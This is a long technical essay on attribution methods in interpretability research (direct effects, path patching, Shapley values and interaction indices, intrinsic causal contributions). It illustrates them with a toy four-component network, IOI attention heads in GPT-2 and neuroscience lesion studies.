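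The method works best near the end of the network. An early head may mostly write information for later heads to use, and applying the unembedding matrix to its output cannot show that effect. Later components may also remove what the early head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of this removal in a four-layer transformer. The output of one first-layer head stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together erase about 90% of it. When Janiak and colleagues stopped those six heads from reading that output, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% on a normal run.

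Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the first head would seem important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited the head with favoring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text, its score stayed the same, so the head was not using the sentence. The scores of four other heads changed a great deal in the same test.

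Strictly speaking, the method is still right about the direct effect. If we freeze the erasing heads, removing the first head's output would change the logits, because the erasing heads would still subtract that missing output. But this direct effect reveals little about what the head does for the model's answer. Janiak and colleagues, who studied one head in one small model, recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching.

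### Freezing the rest of the four-component example

A, R and C are 1, B is 0 and Y is 4 on the run where both inputs are 1. A component's direct effect is the drop in Y when we set that component to 0 and hold the others fixed.

Setting A to 0 changes nothing, because R stays at 1 and Y does not depend directly on A. Setting R to 0 lowers Y from 4 to 1, because B is frozen at 0 and cannot carry the signal. B is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. Setting C to 0 lowers Y to 3. The table also shows the total effect and the natural indirect effect, with every effect given as a drop in Y.

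| | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The direct score correctly ranks R above B, whereas removal scored both 0. But A, which brought the signal in, now scores 0.

R's direct and indirect effects do not add up to its total effect. To find the indirect effect, we leave R at 1 and set B to 1, the value it would have if R were 0. Y stays at 4 because the signal counts only once, so the indirect effect is 0. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to 3, while the total effect is 0. Gaps between direct and total effects also occur in real language models.

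### Whatever stands last

The scores for A and R suggest an objection to the whole view, which is that it favours the last component in the chain. R adds nothing to what it receives from A, yet it gets all the credit because Y reads R. If we add a second relay, S = R, and let Y read S instead of R, then S scores 3 and R scores 0, even though R still does exactly what it did before.

As with the trains, the scores also depend on how finely one describes the system. Pearl defines a direct effect as influence that does not pass through "other variables in the model". *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes an effect that is direct with respect to one intermediate variable even though it runs through another. Leaving R and B out of the example gives A a score of 3. Similarly, in path patching, Wang and colleagues count a head's influence as direct even if it passes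 through MLP layers. Someone who also froze the MLP layers could get different scores from the same network.

This is less of a problem when the question is about the last step. Direct effects are the right thing to look for when asking which heads write "Mary" into the output, which is why path patching found the name movers. But the direct effect is a poor general measure of intrinsic importance, because adding or leaving out a relay can switch a component's score between 3 and 0.

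### Scoring edges or whole paths

One reply is to score edges or whole paths instead of crediting each effect to a single component. If the path from A through R to Y scores 3, we don't have to decide whether to credit A or R.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend path patching to any set of paths. They illustrate the method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

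f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from the input to the output. Researchers can give each appearance its own copy of the input and send an altered prompt down one path and the original prompt down the other three. This matches Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model, which is that these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The paths in that explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the heads did. Adding paths that carry information about several recent tokens, and paths for a separate tendency to repeat earlier words, raised this to 73.5%. A single score for each head would not have shown which paths were missing from the explanation.

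In the four-component example, scoring whole paths works better than scoring single edges. To score the edge from A to R, we set R's input from A to 0. R becomes 0, the backup takes over, and Y stays at 4, so this edge scores 0. The edge from R to Y scores 3, so the last step again gets the credit. The whole path from A through R to Y scores 3 if we keep sending the original signal along the other paths. Adding a second relay makes the path longer but doesn't change its score.

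There are far too many paths to score them all. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that the number of edges grows quadratically as layers are added, and the number of paths grows much faster. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of twelve heads or none, and then through the MLP layer or around it. This gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths over twelve layers, before counting token positions. Separating the positions adds more connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses separate query, key and value edges to describe how a head moves information between positions. Edge scores therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the model.

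A set of paths can also explain a behaviour without including everything that contributes to it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components explains the output perfectly, so the remaining components look unimportant even though they contribute in the same way.

Path scores also don't determine how much any one component matters. The obvious rule is to add up the scores of all the paths through it. In the example, this gives 3 for A, 3 for R, 0 for B and 1 for C. These add up to 7, although Y is only 4, because the rule counts the same signal twice.

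Paths also don't have scores independent of one another. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes a standard definition that switches the paths from one input value to another in sequence and credits each path with the resulting change in the output. The changes always add up to the total effect, but the order can decide which path gets the credit. In the example, the signal has three paths to Y: through R, through the backup B, and through R to B, where R keeps B inactive. If we switch off the path through R first, Y falls by 3 and that path gets the credit. If we first switch off the path from R to B, B becomes active and Y stays at 4. Switching off the path through R then changes nothing, and Y falls only when we switch off the path through B. This order credits all 3 points to B's path, although B carried nothing on the actual run.

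The intermediate steps require R to have two values at once. When we switch off only the path through R, Y must receive R as 0 while B receives it as 1. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that researchers can't work out the path's effect from ordinary data when a recanting witness is present, because each edge leaving the cause can carry only one value of the cause. In a network, researchers can make two copies of R and compute the answer, but they are then measuring a state that the unaltered network could never be in.

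## View three: average over every combination of components (Shapley values)

Path scores in the four-component example depend on the order in which you switch the paths off. You can avoid choosing an order by trying them all and averaging the scores. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers have since applied it to genes, brain areas and attention heads.

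The case for averaging is that a component's worth depends on which other components are present, while a removal test measures it only with all the others intact. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra as an example. Removing one string player changes little, because the others usually cover for the missing player, but removing the whole string section can spoil the performance. Anyone who tested the players one at a time would conclude that the strings hardly matter. On this view, a component's intrinsic importance is the average difference it makes across every combination of the others.

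### The formula and its axioms

A coalition is a set of components that the tester leaves in place while removing all the others. Let N be the set of all n components. Let v(S) be the outcome when only coalition S is in place, minus the outcome when nothing is, so that v(∅) = 0. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the difference i makes when it joins S. The formula therefore gives the average change from adding i when the components are added one at a time in random order. An ordinary removal test covers only the orderings in which i is added last.

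As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes, this is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies four axioms. For the components of a network, they mean the following:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N), the gap between the intact network's outcome and the outcome with every component removed. Adding up path scores in the example gave 7 for an output of 4, which this axiom rules out.
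- **Symmetry.** Two components get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- **Null player.** A component scores zero if its arrival never changes anything.
- **Additivity.** If one outcome is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A head's score for the average of many prompts, for example, is the average of its scores on each prompt.

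As with single removals, the scores depend on the baseline.

### The four-component example in every order

When both inputs are 1, the signal reaches the output only if the source, A, is in place together with the relay, R, or the backup, B. The game is therefore

v = 3·[A and (R or B)] + C,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The independent writer, C, adds 1 whenever it arrives, so only the order of the other three matters.

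| Order of arrival | A adds | R adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, R | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| R, A, B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, R | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, R, A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C scores 1, which brings the total to 4. A gets credit for bringing in the signal, which its direct effect of 0 didn't reflect, and R gets some credit even though its removal score was 0. But B gets the same score as R, even though R did the work on the actual run and B did nothing.

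The symmetry axiom requires R and B to have equal Shapley values, because each adds 3 to a coalition that contains A but neither of them, and nothing to a coalition without A. The function v records only what each coalition achieves, so it omits the fact that R keeps B inactive when both are present, while B never keeps R inactive.

All of B's credit comes from the order A, B, R, in which B runs while R is missing. The unaltered network is never in that state, because R is always 1 when A is 1. The same objection applies to larger networks, where the output with half the heads removed may reflect spoofing more than what the remaining heads normally do.

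Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, reply that interventions are meant to measure behaviour in unnatural states. They define the quantity of interest as the outcome under the intervention, so the score cannot be a poor estimate of something more natural. This makes the score well defined, but does not show that it describes how the network ordinarily operates.

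A more practical answer, from Held and Yang (2022) in *Shapley Head Pruning*, is to remove heads in a random order and stop once fewer than half remain, which keeps the estimates closer to the intact network. In the example, averaging only over removals that leave at least two of the four components gives 3 for A, 0.5 each for R and B, and 1 for C. R and B are still tied, and the values add up to 5, so efficiency no longer holds.

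A second objection is that dividing credit fairly is not the same as explaining what happened. Treating R and B alike makes sense for deciding how much to spend on protecting each component from failure, because either can do the job, but not for explaining why Y was 4 on this run. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) defends the Shapley value by arguing that its axioms leave only one possible measure. But that argument works only if we already want to divide the outcome into shares and accept that v contains everything relevant to the division. View four covers causal and asymmetric variants of the Shapley value, which also use the direction of the equations.

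### Sampling the orderings

Ten components have 1,024 coalitions, which a computer can run through quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers have to estimate the Shapley values.

Shapley values are usually estimated by drawing random orderings of the components. One ordering of n components takes about n evaluations and gives one contribution for each component. A thousand orderings of 144 heads would take about 144,000 evaluations, compared with 144 for removing each head once, and each evaluation may cover hundreds of prompts. The error also shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of orderings. R adds 3 in one sixth of orderings and nothing in the rest, so an estimate from 100 orderings would typically miss R's true value of 0.5 by about 0.11. Reducing that error to 0.011 would take 10,000 orderings.

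Held and Yang wanted to find harmful heads, meaning those with negative Shapley values. To save computation, they kept a running confidence interval for each head's value and stopped sampling a head once its whole interval was above zero.

KernelSHAP, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses to score words and parts of images, computes Shapley values by regression. It fits one number per component so that the sum of the numbers for the members of each coalition S is as close as possible to v(S). The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With the right weights, fitting all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, and fitting a sample of them gives an estimate.

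### Lesions in brains and in a game-playing network

Neuroscientists applied Shapley values to networks well before researchers applied them to language models. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats parts of a nervous system as players and removes them by lesioning. They tested it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and on data from experiments that temporarily shut down parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

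Nobody can carry out every combination of lesions on an animal, so researchers train a predictor to estimate the missing results. Kaufman and colleagues analysed experiments on eight pairs of sensory neurons in a small worm. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and a predictor supplied the other 225. In cross-validation, it explained 65–80% of the variation, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the final scores are more accurate than this suggests, because errors in many predictions tend to cancel out in the average, provided they aren't all in the same direction. One pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found the chemicals better without it. This fits other evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxins.

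Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested Shapley analysis on cases with known answers. They chose one or two of 41 brain areas to support an imaginary function, then calculated how the real lesions of 581 stroke patients would have affected it. Shapley analysis and another method that considers all areas together identified the chosen areas much more accurately than two methods that consider one area at a time. A stroke often damages several neighbouring areas, so an area may look important only because its neighbour is. Researchers can ablate a single attention head without damaging others, so the study is not evidence that single ablations in language models go wrong in the same way.

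Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved an artificial network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections had almost no effect. But removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 orderings, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron.

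They then recorded the network's activity to find out why. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 dominates the other actions and the player freezes. Removing the connection from the input neuron as well restores normal play.

The Shapley values pointed to an interaction that single removals had missed, but the single removal still correctly shows that the intact network can do without neuron 0. The explanation for the interaction came from studying the activity and the connections, not from the values. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that a Shapley value does not reveal what computation an element performs, and they treat it as a first step in deciding where to look. This defence of Shapley values is more modest and more convincing than the appeal to the axioms.

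### Attention heads

Held and Yang calculated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, based on accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative value for the other 14 languages. For each language, they removed the four to nine heads whose values were reliably negative, and accuracy rose in all 15 languages without retraining. In Chinese, it rose from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili.

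The pruning results show that the scores contain useful information, but not that averaging over coalitions was necessary. Held and Yang compared their method with random pruning and a gradient-based score, but not with removing heads one at a time.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used the same procedure to study grammar in two English models, BERT and RoBERTa. They scored every head on each of 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped the constructions by how similar their head scores were. Constructions that linguists classify together often ended up in the same group. Removing just the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction greatly reduced accuracy.

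Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides a single head's contribution among its query, its key and the information it moves. Each of the three comes from either the original prompt or an altered one, which makes eight combinations per head. On the IOI task, the name movers' scores came mostly from their queries, which is consistent with the S-inhibition heads' role of changing those queries.

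Another shortcut is to ignore large coalitions. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scores each head from its own term and half of each term it shares with one other head, and leaves out terms that involve three or more heads. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. But Bouchaffra's measurements give little reason to leave out the terms for three or more heads. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair terms were between about 5.4 and 6.2, and the example he gives of a three-head term was about −5.4. His scores are also based on the variety of the heads' attention patterns, not the effect of ablating the heads, so they do not measure importance in the sense of a removal test.

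### Scores for pairs

A single number per component is a poor description of how components work together. In the four-component example, A's Shapley value predicts an output of 2 when only A is present, but the actual output is 0. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests on language models in which Shapley-based scores for parts of the input predicted the outcomes of coalitions worse than guessing the average.

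The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of components a score as well. For components i and j it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ].

The second bracket compares what the pair adds to coalition T with what its members add separately. Researchers usually read a positive index as synergy (the two achieve more together) and a negative one as redundancy (they overlap). In the example, the index is 1.5 for A and R, 1.5 for A and B, and −1.5 for R and B. It therefore identifies R and B as substitutes, but it still does not show which of them carried the signal.

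Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation because the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. ProxySPEX reduces this computation by training a simple model to predict the outcomes of coalitions, then extracting the interactions from that model. Butler and colleagues applied it to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and could remove more heads than with a method that ignores interactions.

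That extra information is not always needed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compared ProxySPEX with a method that scores heads separately, using each to find the five heads that matter most for school mathematics in the same model. The simpler method did about as well with 300 evaluations covering all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations covering only 96. But the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size, so the comparison may understate what ProxySPEX can do.

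### Why one number per pair can mislead

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single number per pair cannot separate three things: what a component contributes regardless of the others, what it duplicates, and what it achieves only in combination. Their proof uses a system with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is the three-way XOR of the inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

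To remove an input, they replace it with a random bit. If even one input is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are, so its average is ½. Only all three inputs together determine it. The interaction between any two inputs then depends on the third:

1. If the third input is missing, all four terms in the bracket are ½, and the bracket is 0.
2. If the third input is present, the bracket is the true output minus ½, which is either +½ or −½.
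3. The Shapley interaction index gives these two cases equal weight, so it is +¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when the output is 0.

The inputs cooperate in the same way on every run, but on half of them the index makes the inputs look redundant. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor, avoid this if they also score groups of three. They then assign the whole effect to the trio and zero to each pair, so anyone who looks only at the pairs will miss the cooperation.

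Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only one kind of system. The sign also changes partly because of the outcome they chose. If the outcome is how close the prediction comes to the right answer, measured by squared error, the index is +¼ on every run. Even then, a reader cannot tell from a pair's score of ¼ that the two inputs are useless without the third.

Their alternative gives each component three numbers. They look at how much the outcome improves when the component joins each possible coalition of the others. Its single effect is the improvement when none of the other components in the game is in place. Then:

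- Uniqueness = the smallest improvement in any coalition
- Redundancy = the single effect − uniqueness
- Synergy = the largest improvement in any coalition − the single effect

Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy add up to the largest improvement. In the XOR system, with squared error, every input has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy ½, which correctly describes inputs that matter only in combination.

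The method does less well on the four-component example. A, R and B all have uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 3. R and B are substitutes, but neither achieves anything without A, so each one's effect on its own is already 0 and adding the other cannot lower it. Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs, by finding the coalition in which two components overlap most, and this does give R and B a redundancy of 3. On artificial data with known roles for each input, the scores for individual inputs correlated with the truth at 0.978 for uniqueness and 0.846 for synergy, but only 0.185 for redundancy. The pair scores for redundancy reached only 0.261, so the method is seriously weak at finding backups.

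### All 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads

Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran all 1,024 coalitions, replacing the heads outside each coalition with their average outputs on sentences with three unrelated names. For each coalition, they measured the logit difference, averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the procedure with five sets of prompts. The computation took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

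| Head | Class | Single effect | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
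| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Head 9.6 has the most unusual scores. Restoring it while the other nine heads are ablated raises the logit difference by 0.153, but adding it to at least one coalition lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues compare this to the behaviour of the backup name movers. The comparison is doubtful, because both Wang and colleagues and the table classify 9.6 as a name mover. A backup head should also add roughly nothing when other heads already perform its function, whereas 9.6 can lower the logit difference considerably.

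Uniqueness and synergy are extremes, so each can depend on just one of the 512 coalitions of the other nine heads. If the network behaves strangely in that coalition, that behavior will distort the score. The objection about unnatural states therefore applies more strongly to these two scores than to a Shapley value, which averages over all 512.

Aghilar and colleagues also describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to activation patching, because they have little or no positive effect alone but substantial synergy. However, they measured each head's effect alone by restoring it while the other nine were ablated. A name mover restored this way lacks the four S-inhibition heads that normally steer it, so its small contribution is not surprising. Wang and colleagues found 9.9 and 10.0 by patching one head at a time in an otherwise intact network.

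The results for pairs fit the known circuit better. The induction head had the strongest synergy with the S-inhibition heads, which use its signal. This synergy averaged 0.383, compared with a redundancy of 0.003. The clearest redundancy, 0.226 with no synergy, was between the induction head and the duplicate token head, which both signal that a name has occurred before. Aghilar and colleagues also predicted that heads of the same class would mostly be redundant, and they report that this held, but their figures for the ten heads show the opposite. Average synergy was 0.272 and redundancy 0.165 among the name movers, and 0.200 and 0.039 among the S-inhibition heads.

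The choice of players affects all of these numbers. The other 134 heads of GPT-2 small, including the circuit's backups, stayed in place throughout this analysis. When Aghilar and colleagues extended it to all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the single effect of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and the synergy of head 9.9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. Redundancy now slightly exceeded synergy within both the name mover and S-inhibition classes. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* deals with a similar problem by adding one player to its 150 brain areas to represent the rest of the brain.

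In the 26-head analysis, the two negative name movers, 11.10 and 10.7, had the largest single effects, at 1.169 and 1.052. These heads lower the logit difference in the intact network, but when either is restored alone, with the rest of the circuit ablated, it raises the logit difference by more than any name mover does.

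## View four: count only what a component adds to what it receives

The Shapley value gave the relay and its backup equal credit because it does not use the equations that connect the components. Those equations show how much of a component's value came from elsewhere. A fourth view defines a component's intrinsic importance as only what it adds to what it receives.

Janzing and colleagues call this quantity the intrinsic causal contribution. In their train example, let D be the delay of each train:

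- D_A = N_A
- D_B = D_A + N_B
- D_C = D_B + N_C

Each N is a noise term, which stands for everything that affects a variable apart from the other variables in its equation. N_B might include slow boarding on train B. Substituting each equation into the next gives D_C = N_A + N_B + N_C. On the day when all three trains left twenty minutes late, N_A was 20 and the other two were 0, so A contributed all of train C's delay.

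The document that three authors pass along works the same way. The first author writes N₁, the second adds a section N₂, and the third adds N₃. The final document is (N₁, N₂, N₃), and each author's contribution is the section that author wrote.

### Measuring how much uncertainty each term removes

For a target Y that varies from case to case, the calculation has four steps:

1. Rewrite Y as a function of the noise terms alone.
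2. Suppose someone already knows a set T of these terms. Work out how uncertain Y remains on average.
3. Reveal one more term, N_j, and record how much the uncertainty falls.
4. Average this fall over every order in which the terms could be revealed, as for a Shapley value.

If variance measures the uncertainty, the fall in step 3 is

E[ Var(Y | N_T) ] − E[ Var(Y | N_T, N_j) ].

Janzing and colleagues also use entropy, which suits targets that are not numbers, such as documents. The averaging in step 4 matters only when the noise terms interact. The train delays add up, so each term removes its own variance regardless of the order.

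DoWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a page of documentation for a causal analysis library, applies the method to 1,000 simulated train delays. Train A's own delays are typically five times as large as those that trains B and C add. A contributes 8.74 to the variance of C's delay, B contributes 0.45 and C contributes 0.35, so A accounts for about 92% of the variance. But holding B's delay constant would remove about 96% of it, because that would also block the delay passed on from A.

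The measure concerns variation in the outcome, not its usual level, so if B added exactly five minutes every day, it would contribute nothing to the variance. Using the average delay as the target quantity does not help, because according to DoWhy, all the scores are then about zero.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, study Shapley values in which interventions set the members of each coalition. They prove that, in a single case, the Shapley value of the target's noise term is the actual outcome minus the outcome expected from the target's parents (the other variables in its equation). This holds if the noise term is added to the rest of the equation and no hidden cause affects both the target and its parents. If train C leaves 25 minutes late when B's delay would lead us to expect 21, C's own share is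 4 minutes.

### Changing what a node adds

Researchers often cannot observe or control noise terms, so it may be unclear what it means to call their contributions causal. Janzing and colleagues address this problem with structure-preserving interventions, which act on the component itself.

An ordinary intervention on train B sets its delay to some value regardless of A. A structure-preserving intervention draws a new value n′ for B's own delay and adds it to A's delay, so that D_B = D_A + n′. If A is 20 minutes late and n′ is 5, B leaves 25 minutes late. B still waits for A, and only what B adds has changed. If n′ comes from the usual distribution of N_B, the delays keep their usual joint distribution, so the intervention never produces an unnatural combination.

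In the document example, a structure-preserving intervention on the second author's version rewrites only the second section, while an ordinary intervention could also change the first.

The scores depend on equations that experiments may not be able to confirm. Suppose X and N are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. In one model Y is the XOR of X and N, and in another Y is N. Y is a fair coin flip in both models, even after someone sets X, so no observation or intervention can tell the models apart. But X gets half the credit in the first model and none in the second. The models differ only in what Y would have been on the same occasion if X had been different.

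### The four-component example with random inputs

Let x and c be independent fair coin flips, and treat them as the noise terms of the source A and the independent writer C. The relay R always equals A, so the backup B is always 0 and the output is

Y = 3x + c.

The variance of a fair coin flip is 0.25, so the variance of Y is 9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Learning x removes 2.25 of this, whether or not we already know c, and learning c removes 0.25. R and B have no noise terms. The intrinsic contributions are therefore 2.25 for A, 0.25 for C and 0 for R and B.

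These scores fit the description of R as a relay that adds nothing. They also give A full credit for the signal, although A acts only through other components. But R and B are tied again, this time at zero, so the measure does not show which of them carried the signal.

The scores of A and C also depend on how we choose to describe the system. If x and c are separate nodes, A only copies x and C only copies c. All the credit then moves to the inputs, and all four components score zero.

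### Why every hidden component scores zero

The same thing happens in a neural network. In a transformer, the prompt and the weights determine the output of every attention head and MLP layer. A head's output can't vary once its input is fixed, so the head has no noise term. Every hidden component therefore contributes zero, and the entire contribution is attributed to the prompt.

This follows from the definition, not from experiments on networks. DoWhy makes the general point that without noise variables, all credit goes to the root node. A language model may choose its next token at random, but the randomness enters after the model has computed the logits, so the heads get no credit for it either.

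Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by scoring only the input features. They merge the hidden layers into one function from features to output, and use a second model to learn how the features affect one another in the world. To check the scores, they set the lower-ranked features to zero and measured how much the network's output changed, with a smaller change being better. On a data set about cars, the total change was 2.52 for intrinsic contributions and 2.72 for the best of seven other methods. On criminal records the figures were about 5.2 and 5.5, and on artificial data most methods tied. This check is itself a removal test, so it is poor evidence that the method captures something removal tests miss.

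The zero scores matter because a network's components work by computing. Suppose one component calculates the XOR of two random input bits and a second copies the result to the output. The output has a variance of 0.25. Each input bit gets 0.125 of it, and both components get zero, even though the first calculated the XOR. In an IOI prompt, both names are there from the start, so the heads can't add information about them, however much they contribute to selecting "Mary".

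### What could replace the noise term

One option is to add artificial noise by letting components fail at random. In the four-component example, suppose R sometimes sends 0 when it should send 1. R still contributes nothing, because B covers every failure. If R and B fail at the same rate, they get equal scores, as they did with Shapley values, because the signal is lost only when both fail. Adding artificial noise therefore measures how well the system withstands damage.

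Another option is to predict each component's output from its inputs with a simple model, such as a linear one, and count the prediction error as the component's own contribution. A copying component would score zero, and the XOR component would score above zero. But the score depends on the predictor, since a good enough one has no error. The errors of different components may also be related, but the definition assumes independent noise terms.

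A third option is to look for effects that depend on combining inputs. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) isolates the effects that variables have only when changed together. In the XOR example, this would show that the two bits matter only in combination. However, it assigns the effect to the pair of bits, so someone would still have to find the component that combines them.

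None of these replacements keeps the original meaning of the measure. Intrinsic contribution traces the variation in an outcome to its source, which inside a network is always the input.

### Shapley values that use the direction of the equations

Several variants of the Shapley value are also meant to distinguish a source of influence from whatever passes it on. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) compares some of them on a chain in which the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone.

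Suppose today is 10 degrees warmer than the yearly average, the season accounts for 6 of those degrees, and each degree adds 100 rentals. The prediction is then 1,000 rentals above average, and the methods divide those 1,000 rentals as follows.

| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value that ignores the link between them | 0 | 1,000 |
| Causal Shapley value | 300 | 700 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 600 | 400 |
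| cc-Shapley value | 300 | 700 |

To compute **causal Shapley values**, we set the variables in a coalition by intervention and let the others respond. If we set the season first, the expected temperature changes too, and the season gets 600. If we set the temperature first, the season adds nothing, so its average is 300. Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into a direct and an indirect part. Here the season's 300 is all indirect and the temperature's 700 is all direct.

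**Asymmetric Shapley values** (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drop the symmetry axiom. The usual version averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which shifts credit from effects to their causes. In a network that predicted income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict later variables such as occupation and marital status.

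In the bike example, the asymmetric score for temperature is 400, the effect of the 4 degrees that the season does not explain. In a linear chain like this one, asymmetric values credit each component with what it adds on a single day, just as intrinsic contributions credit it with what it adds to the variance over many days. If the season determined the temperature completely, the temperature would be a pure relay and would score zero. Its causal Shapley value would still be half the total, because setting a relay by intervention changes the outcome even if the relay normally adds nothing.

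The fixed order can misplace credit when variables interact. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a target that is the product of two independent variables, each with an average of zero. Learning the first does not change the expected product, so the second gets all the credit. When one variable causes another, an interaction like this can shift credit to the later variable, although the method is supposed to favour root causes. Intrinsic contributions avoid this in the product example because they average over both orders.

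In the four-component example, these methods account for the difference between Y's value of 4 when both inputs are 1 and its average of 2 over random inputs.

| | Intrinsic contribution to variance | Asymmetric Shapley value | Causal or cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, causal Shapley values distinguish R from B. Setting R to 1 raises the expected output, while setting B to its actual value of 0 never changes anything. This result depends on letting absent components respond. If we use the causal order A, R, B but keep absent components at 0, as in an ablation, R gets all 3 points and A gets none.

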